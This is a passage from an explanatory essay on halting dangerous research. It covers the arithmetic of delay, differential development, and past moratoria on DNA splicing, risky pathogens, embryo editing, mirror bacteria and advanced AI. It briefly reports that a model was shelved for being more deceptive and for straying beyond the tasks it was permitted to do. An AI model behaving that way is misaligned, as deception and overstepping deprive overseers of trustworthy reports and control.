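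The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic had caused about 4.5 million deaths by the end of that year. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London calculated that vaccines then prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year of use. In 2025, John Ioannidis and colleagues put the number much lower, at about 2.5 million up to late 2024, partly because they assumed that the virus killed a smaller share of the people it infected. Even by the lower estimate, vaccines saved a great many lives, although they came late and were far from perfect.

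The speed depended on research that a broad halt would have stopped. Scientists had spent years learning to make vaccines from messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery. Others had studied the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS and learned how to stabilise the protein that a vaccine has to imitate. The speed also depended on money, as Hughes would have expected. The American government committed more than 10 billion dollars to developing and buying vaccines before anyone knew which would work.

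If the Covid-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident, the broad field of research that produced the vaccines also caused the pandemic's deaths, which may outnumber the deaths the vaccines prevented. A halt limited to the suspected experiments might then have avoided the pandemic and kept most of the protection the field offers, because those experiments did not produce the vaccines.

An engineered plague could be much harder to stop than Covid-19, which killed fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infected. An attacker might choose something deadlier and release it in many cities at once. Distribution would also be a problem, since fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of Covid-19 vaccine by the end of 2021. Eleven months would be far too slow against Drexler's machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds, so defenders would need a countermeasure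 before the machine was released.

### When is a delay worth it?

Whether to wait depends on how dangerous waiting is. Suppose people face a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe every year, and a new technology would end this danger. Developing it now carries a one-time 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If they first spend 20 years on safety research, that risk falls to 5 percent.

In an example with invented numbers, going ahead with a technology now gives a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Waiting means first getting through 20 years, with a 99.9 percent chance of surviving each year, or about 98 percent overall. There is then a 95 percent chance of developing the technology safely. Multiplying the two gives 93.1 percent, so the delay is worth it in this example, but changing a single assumption can reverse the answer.

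| Assumption | Develop now | Wait 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 90% | 93.1% |
| The yearly danger is 0.5 percent | 90% | 85.9% |
| Waiting does not make the technology safer | 90% | 88.2% |
| Less careful people take over the work, and the risk rises to 15 percent | 90% | 83.3% |
| The technology does not end the yearly danger (chances over the first 20 years) | 88.2% | 93.1% |

The delay is not worthwhile if the yearly danger exceeds about 0.27 percent. Natural extinction risks are far below that, so someone who wants to hurry has to point to other dangers, such as war or engineered disease, and explain how the technology would end them. In the last row, the yearly danger continues either way, so waiting does not add to it.

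On these figures, a permanent ban does worse than a delay. The yearly risk accumulates, and after about 105 years the chance of having avoided catastrophe falls below the 90 percent chance people would have had by going ahead at once.

The table leaves out people who die of ordinary causes during the wait. Bostrom (2026) focused on these deaths in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumed that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could lengthen the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, people alive today gain years on average whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. This limit depends on the assumed 1,400 years, and would fall to 33 percent if AI added only 20 years to the average remaining life.

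When Bostrom allowed for progress in safety, the best delay was usually a few years at most. In many cases he favoured moving quickly until superintelligence was ready, then pausing briefly before release, because researchers would learn most from testing the actual system. Waiting was less useful when safety research progressed very slowly, and he warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

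Bostrom's calculation counts only people already alive. He had shown in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worth it to reduce the risk of extinction. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, wrote that the new paper came as a shock from a leading advocate of reducing such risks, and that he found rushing ahead abhorrent in present circumstances. Much of this dispute is about whose lives count, which better forecasts would not settle.

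### Getting the protection first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, a policy that draws on both sides of the debate. He doubted that a ban on self-replicating weapons could be completely effective, but he thought governments could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. He argued that they should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

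If a weapon is ten years away and the defence against it is fifteen, people will be vulnerable for five years. A halt that delays both by ten years leaves the same gap. If governments instead slow the weapon by three years and speed up the defence by three, the defence arrives a year before the weapon. This approach is consistent with both Reynolds's point about the window of vulnerability and Joy's point that some work should be held back. Joy came close to this idea in 2003, when he told Reiss that people should "give the good guys a head start". The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* agreed.

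Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a later version in a 2023 essay. He called it d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In a sequel, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagined a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months. Because air filters have already slowed the virus, it is enough for 60 percent of people to wear a mask when a pocket detector beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The arithmetic is the same as in the 70 percent example above.

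Buterin mainly added that defences should not concentrate power, because the authority in charge may be the danger. He opposed a general slowdown, partly because delay does harm and partly because whoever cheats gets ahead. But he found one criticism compelling: if superintelligence is only about five years away, there may be no time to build all these defences, and people may have to slow the dangerous work too. If legal liability proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. That is close to a moratorium, though he wanted it kept ready for an emergency, not imposed at once.

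### When protection and danger come from the same work

All of this assumes that someone can tell protective research from dangerous research. The Australian scientists who made the lethal mousepox virus were trying to develop a contraceptive for mice. In 2003 the American virologist Mark Buller reported a version that killed even vaccinated mice treated with an antiviral drug. He had made it to look for a defence, and an antibody did save some of the mice. It is unclear how a policy of speeding up defences and slowing down weapons would apply to an experiment like that. The AI worm raises the same difficulty. Its makers said it could help the world prepare for such attacks, yet they withheld details that could help an attacker (Mogensen, 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*).

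According to Bostrom, work that helps attack and defence equally is "neutral" for security unless a responsible country does it first and gains a lead. Most countries consider themselves responsible, so they could use this exception to justify an arms race.

The objection that a halt would leave people less safe is weaker for some kinds of protection. Air filters, protective clothing and sewage testing for disease are of little use to an attacker, and governments can promote them without deciding what to do about research like the mousepox experiment. The objection is strongest for AI. Bostrom in 2002 listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up because it could help with other dangers, while Joy counted intelligent machines among the dangers.

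## What happened when researchers called for a halt in their own fields?

Joy's critics predicted that scientists would ignore a halt, or that it would stop the wrong work. Scientists have called for halts in their own fields several times since the 1970s, so both predictions can be checked against what happened. Biologists have asked for a stop to certain experiments in splicing DNA, altering influenza viruses, editing human embryos and building mirror-image bacteria, and they mostly got it, at least for a while. AI researchers have asked for a pause in training more powerful models but did not get one.

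### Splicing DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked him what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found an easy way to copy spliced genes in bacteria, which meant that many laboratories would soon be able to do such work. In April 1974 Berg met a small group at MIT that included James Watson and the virologist David Baltimore, and they decided to ask scientists everywhere to postpone such experiments.

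In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in *Science* that July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. According to Time's *Doomsday*, one kind used animal tumour viruses and the other would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The halt was to last until somebody had tried to evaluate the hazards and resolved some of the open questions. Scientists could realistically meet that condition within months, unlike the ETC Group's later demand that society first understand molecular manufacturing.

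The request had no legal force and many scientists protested, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Cohen and Boyer had signed the letter, so the people best able to do the experiments were among those asking for the halt. Anyone who broke it would probably have had trouble publishing the results or winning the next grant.

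The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, along with lawyers, journalists and officials. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more hazardous. Laboratories would use physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. Scientists would keep putting off a few experiments, including some with DNA from the most dangerous germs.

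In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, turned these principles into guidelines. Following them is a condition of funding, so an institution that ignores them can lose its grants (NIH, 2026). Companies that took no federal money could legally ignore them, though most said they would comply. NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years, when the feared accidents had not happened. In August 2026 it published a draft replacement in its *Request for Comment* (2026), which would extend the policy to natural germs and toxins, and to privately funded work at any institution that receives NIH money.

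The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* noted that nobody had yet found a practical use for the techniques, but commercial interest was already growing. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In 1977, a University of California team racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified, and had to redo the work. The seven-month moratorium might have been much harder to keep if it had started that year.

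Watson soon regretted signing the letter because he thought the danger was imaginary. He may have been right, but nobody could have known that in 1974, and the halt did little harm. The scientists at Asilomar made their task easier by leaving biological weapons and the ethics of altering people off the agenda.

### Altered influenza viruses

By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two research groups, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how a board that advises the American government first recommended that journals publish the work without some details. The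 board reversed that recommendation in March 2012, unanimously for one revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

In January 2012 the leaders of the two groups and 37 colleagues promised to stop this kind of research for 60 days. They extended the pause, which lasted a year. It was voluntary, though it drew worldwide attention and only a few laboratories did such work. The researchers also decided when to end it. By then NIH had discussed new funding rules with them, and it issued those rules the following month.

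Epstein thinks the most important of those rules was that a virus had to be one that could arise in nature. Otherwise scientists would be creating a danger that people would never have faced, and studying it would protect them only from the research itself. The rule is a good way to apply Joy's idea of giving up some research, because it identifies experiments that have risks but hardly any defensive value. Epstein points out that the 2024 American policy left the rule out.

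A second halt came from the government. In 2014 federal laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of these accidents involved an engineered virus, but they made it harder to trust laboratories to contain one. A group of scientists called for curbs on creating potential pandemic germs until somebody had measured the risks and benefits. Another group, which included the leaders of both ferret studies, replied that the research was safe and essential.

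That October the White House suspended federal funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals. Agencies could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and about half soon received exemptions. Officials had promised to lift the pause once they had a new policy, which took until December 2017. The policy replaced the pause with a review of each proposal, and in 2018 the government approved new work by both groups that had started the controversy.

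President Trump ordered the third halt in May 2025. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research that makes a germ or toxin more dangerous, until a new policy was ready. The 2014 pause had covered three kinds of virus, but this order covered every infectious agent that can cause disease.

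By July NIH had suspended more than 40 projects. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis, a disease that killed 1.3 million people in a year. In most of these studies, researchers were looking for the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics or escape the immune system, and in some they were trying to weaken it. NIH's deputy director had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list after the agency's own reviewers judged them safe. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions would make it harder to develop treatments and tests.

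Reynolds and Hughes had warned that a halt would block defensive research, and the tuberculosis suspensions are the best evidence that they were right. But those suspensions resulted from a broad definition and from officials overruling their own experts. The pauses of 2012 and 2014 blocked much less defensive research.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding any more dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy was due within 120 days and came more than ten months late. An independent body reviews projects that might turn into such research, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Institutions that receive federal money must also report privately funded work of this kind, but officials acknowledged that they would need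 a new law to stop all such work. Purely computational research is mostly exempt.

Some scientists who wanted tighter control worried that the wording of the new rules was too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that suspended projects would stay suspended until the agency had written its guidance and the review body existed. Some of the projects had already been waiting for about a year.

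### Editing human embryos

By 2015 the gene-editing method CRISPR had made it cheap and fairly easy to change chosen genes, and that March two groups of scientists called for restraint. One, writing in *Nature*, wanted scientists to stop editing human embryos even in the laboratory. The other, writing in *Science*, included Berg, Baltimore and the CRISPR developer Jennifer Doudna. It discouraged any attempt to produce a child but thought laboratory research could go on. A month later Chinese scientists published the first experiment in editing human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. In December an international meeting, like the *Science* group, asked scientists not to start pregnancies with edited embryos but accepted laboratory research.

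The Chinese scientist He Jiankui ignored the call for a halt. In November 2018, as Foong (2025) recounts in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, he announced the birth of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, whose genes he said he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year. The twins' father had HIV, but fertility clinics already had a safe way to keep a father's infection from reaching his children. Joy had wanted scientists to report dangerous colleagues, but none of the several American scientists who knew about He's plan beforehand made it public.

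A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, and China later amended its criminal law to cover implanting edited embryos. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that he returned to gene-editing research after his release, without the government's support.

The births led to a stronger appeal. In March 2019 Berg joined Eric Lander and 16 others in *Nature* in calling for a global moratorium on pregnancies with edited embryos. Lander had wanted an absolute ban in 2000, but he and his co-authors proposed a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country could allow particular uses if it first gave notice and held a public debate. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reported that NIH director Francis Collins strongly supported them but other scientists did not. The organisers of the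 2018 meeting where He spoke, which Baltimore chaired, condemned He's experiment but also called for a rigorous route towards clinical trials.

Governments never agreed on a worldwide moratorium on heritable genome editing, but many already had national laws against it. It is illegal in much of the world, including most of Europe, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*. In the United States, a clause that Congress has put in its annual spending laws since 2015 prevents the drug regulator from considering any application to try it.

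In May 2025 the main organisations in cell and gene therapy, including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), called for a ten-year global moratorium on editing the human germline (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). ISCT (2025) cited the lack of evidence that the method is safe, the lack of ethical agreement and the small number of patients who would need it as other treatments improve. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* pointed out that the statement has no legal force.

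These organisations represent people who develop somatic gene therapy, so they had little to lose from the moratorium. They may even benefit from it, because a disaster with edited babies could turn the public against their treatments. This doesn't make their reasons wrong, but their restraint is less impressive than that of the scientists who stopped their own experiments in 1974.

In 2025 the American start-ups Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio were pursuing embryo editing. Preventive, whose backers included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had raised about 30 million dollars. The company promised to do research first and not to proceed if the method proved unsafe. That November, the three organisations responded to such companies by repeating their call in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

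Embryo editing still has a safety problem. In June 2026 ISCT highlighted a report that base editing, a newer method that changes single letters of DNA, had corrected some mutations in human embryos but created others. That August, Smith and Hunt (2026) argued in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* for waiting at least another ten years. Nobody is publicly known to have repeated He's experiment, so the restraint has mostly held since 2015, with one serious breach. However, nobody outside a clinic could easily tell whether a child's genes had been edited.

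### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" components. A mirror bacterium would have the reversed form of each of these molecules. Evolution could not produce such a bacterium step by step, but scientists might eventually build one.

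In December 2024, 38 scientists asked that nobody create mirror life. Some of them had spent years working towards it, as two of them wrote in Think Global Health, and most had at first doubted that it was very dangerous. They changed their minds after studying how other organisms would respond to it. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might hardly react to a mirror bacterium, whose molecules are reversed. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might not be able to eat it. It could find less food than its natural relatives, but perhaps enough to spread. The scientists could not rule out a worst case in which it would cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

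Scientists at Asilomar had relied partly on bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues considered the same safeguard for mirror bacteria but rejected it because the bacteria might evolve a way around it, and other scientists could remove it or make a version without it. Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could deploy them across every ecosystem. The benefits of building the organism would also be small. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs because the body has trouble breaking them down, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell.

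The case of mirror bacteria comes close to satisfying the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's conditions for strong precaution. Nobody can calculate reliable odds, people would lose little by giving up mirror bacteria, and the worst outcome would be unacceptable. It is also probably the best example so far of Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment. Adamala and colleagues wanted funders to refuse any project to create a mirror organism, and they wanted controls on a few of the final steps towards one, such as making a complete mirror genome. They asked for no new restrictions on mirror drugs and wanted most research on synthetic cells to continue. Joy would have recognised the danger of a self-replicating organism that nobody could recall, but Adamala and colleagues proposed giving up much less than he seemed to want.

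The main weakness in their case is that parts of it cannot be tested safely. Nobody can confirm that a mirror bacterium would outcompete natural ones without making one. Members of the National University of Singapore acknowledged this in *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, published in The Straits Times, though they supported the warning.

Several of the authors helped to plan meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, according to *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024). The most recent was in Singapore in September 2026. In March 2026, scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General had called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to work out rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee wanted a worldwide moratorium. The United States prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms in a footnote to its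 July 2026 policy on dangerous germs. Eleven days later, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out any policy on the subject.

There is still no binding worldwide rule, and many existing restrictions don't cover private money. Scientists disagree about how early to stop, since many steps towards a mirror bacterium are useful in themselves. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a report by the research organisation RAND, which recommends that the United States work openly with China because secrecy would encourage a race. RAND also warns that some people might go ahead because they don't believe in the danger or think they could control it.

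Nobody has had to give up much so far for the halt on creating mirror life. Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to create it was at least a decade away, so nobody could have broken the halt in the two years it has lasted. The halt will be harder to maintain when a laboratory gets close to that ability.

### Advanced AI

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the open letter that McKibben supported. The signatories wanted laboratories to use the six-month pause to develop shared safety rules. If the companies would not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories argued that society had paused dangerous technologies before, including germline editing and gain-of-function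 research.

No leading company agreed to pause. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but it kept improving GPT-4. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. Anthropic released a new model in July, before the six months were over. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter, whereas the scientists who asked for a halt in 1974 included those who could do the experiments.

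In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a second appeal, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that people could build it safely and control it, and strong public support for doing so. These conditions for lifting the prohibition make it a moratorium. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and people as far apart in politics as Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. No government has adopted the prohibition, and companies have continued to work on more capable systems.

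The second request was narrower in one way, since it would have let companies keep improving ordinary AI products. But superintelligence is much harder to define than mirror bacteria. Nobody knows exactly where it begins, so a company might be about to build a superintelligence without knowing it.

The AI company Anthropic had also said since 2023 that it would pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The example of the two countries shows why a company might refuse to stop alone, but every company can use that argument. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the February decision. According to the center's newsletter, more than 1,000 people had signed the statement within a week.

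OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it had permission to do. The decision must have been costly, because the company had planned to release the model in October. But OpenAI withheld a product that had failed the company's own tests, and it did not stop the research.

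### Why did some halts hold?

| Case | Who called for it | What stopped | How long | How it was enforced | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA splicing, 1974 | Berg and ten colleagues | Two kinds of experiment | 7 months | Pressure from colleagues | Most work resumed under guidelines |
| Influenza, 2012 | 39 flu researchers | Work to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals | 1 year | Their own promise | They declared it over |
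| Influenza, SARS and MERS, 2014 | The White House, after an appeal by scientists | Federal funding for some experiments | 3 years and 2 months | Loss of funding | Review of each proposal |
| Dangerous germs, 2025 | President Trump | Federal funding for a much wider range | Since May 2025 | Loss of funding | A permanent funding ban, with review of doubtful cases |
| Germline editing, 2015 | Scientists, and later industry groups | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Since 2015, with a breach in 2018 | National laws, including prison | Continues |
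| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | 38 scientists | Attempts to create them | Since December 2024 | Refusal of funding, including a US ban in 2026 | Continues |
| Advanced AI, 2023 and 2025 | The Future of Life Institute and many AI researchers | Nothing | – | Nothing | Companies carried on |

Having only a few laboratories to persuade surely helps, and it may explain why 39 flu researchers could keep a promise for a year, but it is not enough. In 2023 perhaps half a dozen companies could have trained a model more powerful than GPT-4, fewer than the number of laboratories that could splice DNA in 1974, and none of them stopped. By contrast, thousands of fertility clinics and biology laboratories have some of the skills needed for germline editing, yet only one scientist is known to have used it to produce children.

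How narrowly a halt is targeted seems to affect the harm it does more than whether researchers obey it. The 2025 funding suspension was broad and badly drafted, but laboratories obeyed it because they needed the money. It also stopped work on tuberculosis and led 40 organisations to oppose it. A halt that meets so much opposition may not outlast the government that imposed it.

Restraint is easier when researchers have a substitute. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can have their embryos screened instead of edited, and drug makers can get mirror molecules from chemists instead of mirror bacteria. The scientists at Asilomar had no substitute for splicing DNA, but they only had to wait seven months. If AI companies had stopped training larger models, they could have kept selling their existing ones, but they would have lost customers to any company that continued.

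The biggest difference between AI and the other cases is money. Microsoft had reportedly agreed to invest 10 billion dollars in OpenAI two months before the 2023 letter, while recombinant DNA research had no products to sell in 1974. Funding also determines who can enforce a halt. NIH can stop a virologist by withdrawing a grant, but no government agency pays for the largest AI models. A government that wanted to stop them would have to pass a law or control the supply of chips.

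These explanations are plausible, but the cases cannot prove them. AI is the only clear failure, and it differs from the other cases in several ways. It involves much more money, the leading researchers' employers opposed the halt, and no outside sponsor could cut the funds. Any one of these differences might have been enough to defeat the pause, so comparing AI with the successful cases cannot show which one did.

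With so few cases, a factor could also match the outcomes by coincidence. Suppose five factors have no effect, and a coin toss decides whether each one is present in each case. Each factor then has a 1 in 32 chance of matching the outcome in all five cases, and the chance that at least one of them does is about 15 percent. The real risk is higher because people usually choose the factors after they know how the cases turned out. They also tend to remember famous halts and forget appeals that nobody answered.

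A halt that holds also doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. DNA splicing turned out to be less dangerous than Berg had feared, and nobody knows whether the influenza pauses prevented an accident. As with Grace's examples, none of the successful halts involved giving up a technology that was already making a lot of money. Germline editing may soon provide a better test of whether a halt can hold when money is at stake. Investors have begun to fund it, while its laws, its safety problems and the alternative of embryo screening are much the same as they were a few years ago.

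## What can researchers and companies do without new laws?

Researchers can choose to halt their work, swear to refuse harmful projects, design machines that can't run out of control, give up a few dangerous designs, or leave hazardous results unpublished. Joy and Kurzweil recommended all of these at one time or another. AI companies have since made written promises about how they will test and guard their models. None of these measures requires a new law, so people can adopt or abandon them quickly.

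### A Hippocratic oath for scientists

When Joy called for an oath like the one doctors take, the Institute for Social Invention in London had already written one. According to The Christian Science Monitor, scientists, engineers and executives would vow not to let nationality, politics, prejudice or material advancement come between their work and their duty to present and future generations. The institute wanted universities to add the oath to their graduation ceremonies and said 18 Nobel laureates had signed it.

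Refusing a job is easier for a Nobel laureate than for an ordinary scientist, and the institute's Nigel Albery worried about scientists being fired for keeping the oath. Supporters started a fund to pay for alternative institutes that would employ these "refugee" scientists.

McGinnis gave four reasons why Joy's oath would fail for AI. Many scientists would refuse to take it because they did not share Joy's forecasts. Governments would not let their scientists keep it, because computing matters too much to national defence. Industry would tempt others with large rewards. And even a scientist who wanted to keep the oath might not know how, because it is hard to predict which discoveries will move AI forward.

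The difficulty of prediction is the most serious of these problems, because even a scientist of perfect integrity could not overcome it. In 2017 a team of mostly Google researchers published a design called the transformer, which they had tested mainly on translation. It became the basis of nearly all the AI models that people now worry about. Even if the team had sworn an oath against dangerous AI, they would have had no obvious reason to stop.

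Soviet history supports McGinnis's point about governments. From 1971, Soviet medical graduates had to swear an oath. Ken Alibek qualified as a doctor a few years after that, but he still later helped run the secret germ weapons programme.

Employers can use threats as well as rewards to influence researchers. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who no longer trusted the company to act responsibly, refused to sign, although he believed refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. The company dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

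Employees have more power when many of them act together. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. But other companies were willing to do the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped the promise.

An oath should work better against a large project than against the lone attacker Joy feared, who has no colleagues to report him. Suppose 50 people work on a secret project, and each has only a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. This assumes that they decide independently, but the fear of prison can silence everyone at once, as it largely did in the Soviet programme. In *The Invisible Future*, Brown and Duguid cited individual refusal by scientists as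 an example of a remedy that seems weak beside the threat.

Doctors obey their profession's rules partly because they can lose their licences. Joy's guilds would have had similar power, since they could refuse to share dangerous information. In the profile quoted by JohnHeron, Joy said that "you couldn't just get the code to the plague or the flu". Sharma (2025), a law professor, has revived the idea of an oath for AI engineers, because they can shape a system before it reaches the public. She would also require licences. But only a government can make it illegal to work without one, so the profession could not create the strongest version of her proposal by itself.

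### Machines that wait for instructions

Engineers can try to make the technology itself safe rather than rely on everyone to keep an oath. In February 1999 Drexler, Merkle, Christine Peterson, Glenn Reynolds and others met in Monterey, California, to write guidelines for molecular nanotechnology. They were still debating whether the guidelines were ready when Joy's essay appeared. Joy joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, four years before he proposed it in the *New York Times Magazine*. The Foresight Institute released the first public version on 14 June, in *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

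The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The Foresight Institute listed several ways to achieve this. A machine could depend on an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or stop working on a set date. Developers could also encrypt its plans in a suitable code, so that a small copying error turns them into nonsense and the copy fails. Without encryption, the same error would normally change one instruction, and the altered machine may still work, which is how evolution gets started.

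The most thorough safeguard is Merkle's broadcast architecture, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes. Its microscopic machines, called constructors, contain no construction plans.

1. A computer of ordinary size, under human control, stores the complete plans.
2. The computer sends out one simple order. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the example "move your arm one nanometer to the left". In Merkle's early design the order travels as sound.
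3. Every constructor within range carries out the order as it arrives. The operators supply the fuel and materials.
4. After enough orders, each constructor has built another constructor, so there are twice as many.
5. The operators repeat the sequence, send different orders to make a product, or switch off the signal.

Thirty doublings would turn one constructor into 2^30, or about a billion. If the operators then switched off the signal, the number would stop growing, whereas self-contained replicators would keep doubling for as long as they had raw materials. A constructor washed down a drain would still have its arm but would receive no instructions.

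Constructors without memory or decoding equipment are also smaller and simpler, and operators can quickly switch them to a new product. An honest manufacturer would therefore have little reason to leave the safeguard out. A saboteur could still take over the computer, and someone who wanted a weapon could put the plans back on board.

Kurzweil wrote that the broadcast architecture is impossible in the biological world, where organisms carry their own instructions. Freitas and Merkle pointed out that plant and animal cells use a kind of broadcasting internally. The nucleus sends RNA messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, which follow them to build proteins. But the cell copies the nucleus along with everything else, so there is no outside signal to switch off. Kurzweil thought nanotechnology might eventually replace the DNA in cells with codes from outside.

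Engineers can build safeguards into the organisms they alter, so "impossible" is too strong. Makers of many gene therapies move the genes a virus needs to copy itself into the factory's cells, so the virus can multiply in the factory but not in the patient. In 2015 teams at Harvard and Yale made gut bacteria that could not live without an artificial amino acid, much like the Foresight "vitamin". These safeguards reduce the danger of accidents, but Kurzweil was right that they don't stop an attacker, who can start with an ordinary virus.

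Few companies had any reason to adopt the Foresight guidelines. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* names Zyvex, which employed Freitas and Merkle, as the first corporate supporter. Zyvex's chief executive wanted funding agencies to demand a pledge to follow the guidelines. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought they might be "a bit too cautious" but could be relaxed later. In 2003 the House of Representatives used the guidelines in drafting a request for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

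In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) turned the guidelines into scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments would rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. He acknowledged that talk of long-term risks and regulation had made acceptance difficult, and that a skilled and determined adversary could get around most of the controls. Nobody has built a replicator of this kind, so the guidelines remain untested in practice. A company that doesn't build replicators, such as a sunscreen maker, could give itself full marks.

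The guidelines do not endorse a treaty. One argument against a treaty was that a ban obeyed by 99.99 percent of developers would leave the technology to the other 0.01 percent. But voluntary guidelines have the same weakness, and there is no reason to expect more developers to follow them than would obey a ban.

### How far apart were Kurzweil and Joy?

In 2000, Kurzweil gave the Foresight rule as one of his main examples of fine-grained relinquishment, and by 2005 he also wanted to keep the genomes of some viruses off the internet. The table compares his position with Joy's, but some of the entries for Joy are interpretations because he was vague.

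| What might be given up | Kurzweil | Joy |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that can copy themselves in nature | Give up | Give up |
| Self-copying machines with their own instructions | Give up | Probably give up |
| Public access to the 1918 influenza genome | Give up | Give up |
| Knowledge that leads towards dangerous designs | Mostly keep pursuing it | Limit it, but he did not say where |
| Nanotechnology as a whole | Continue | Unclear |
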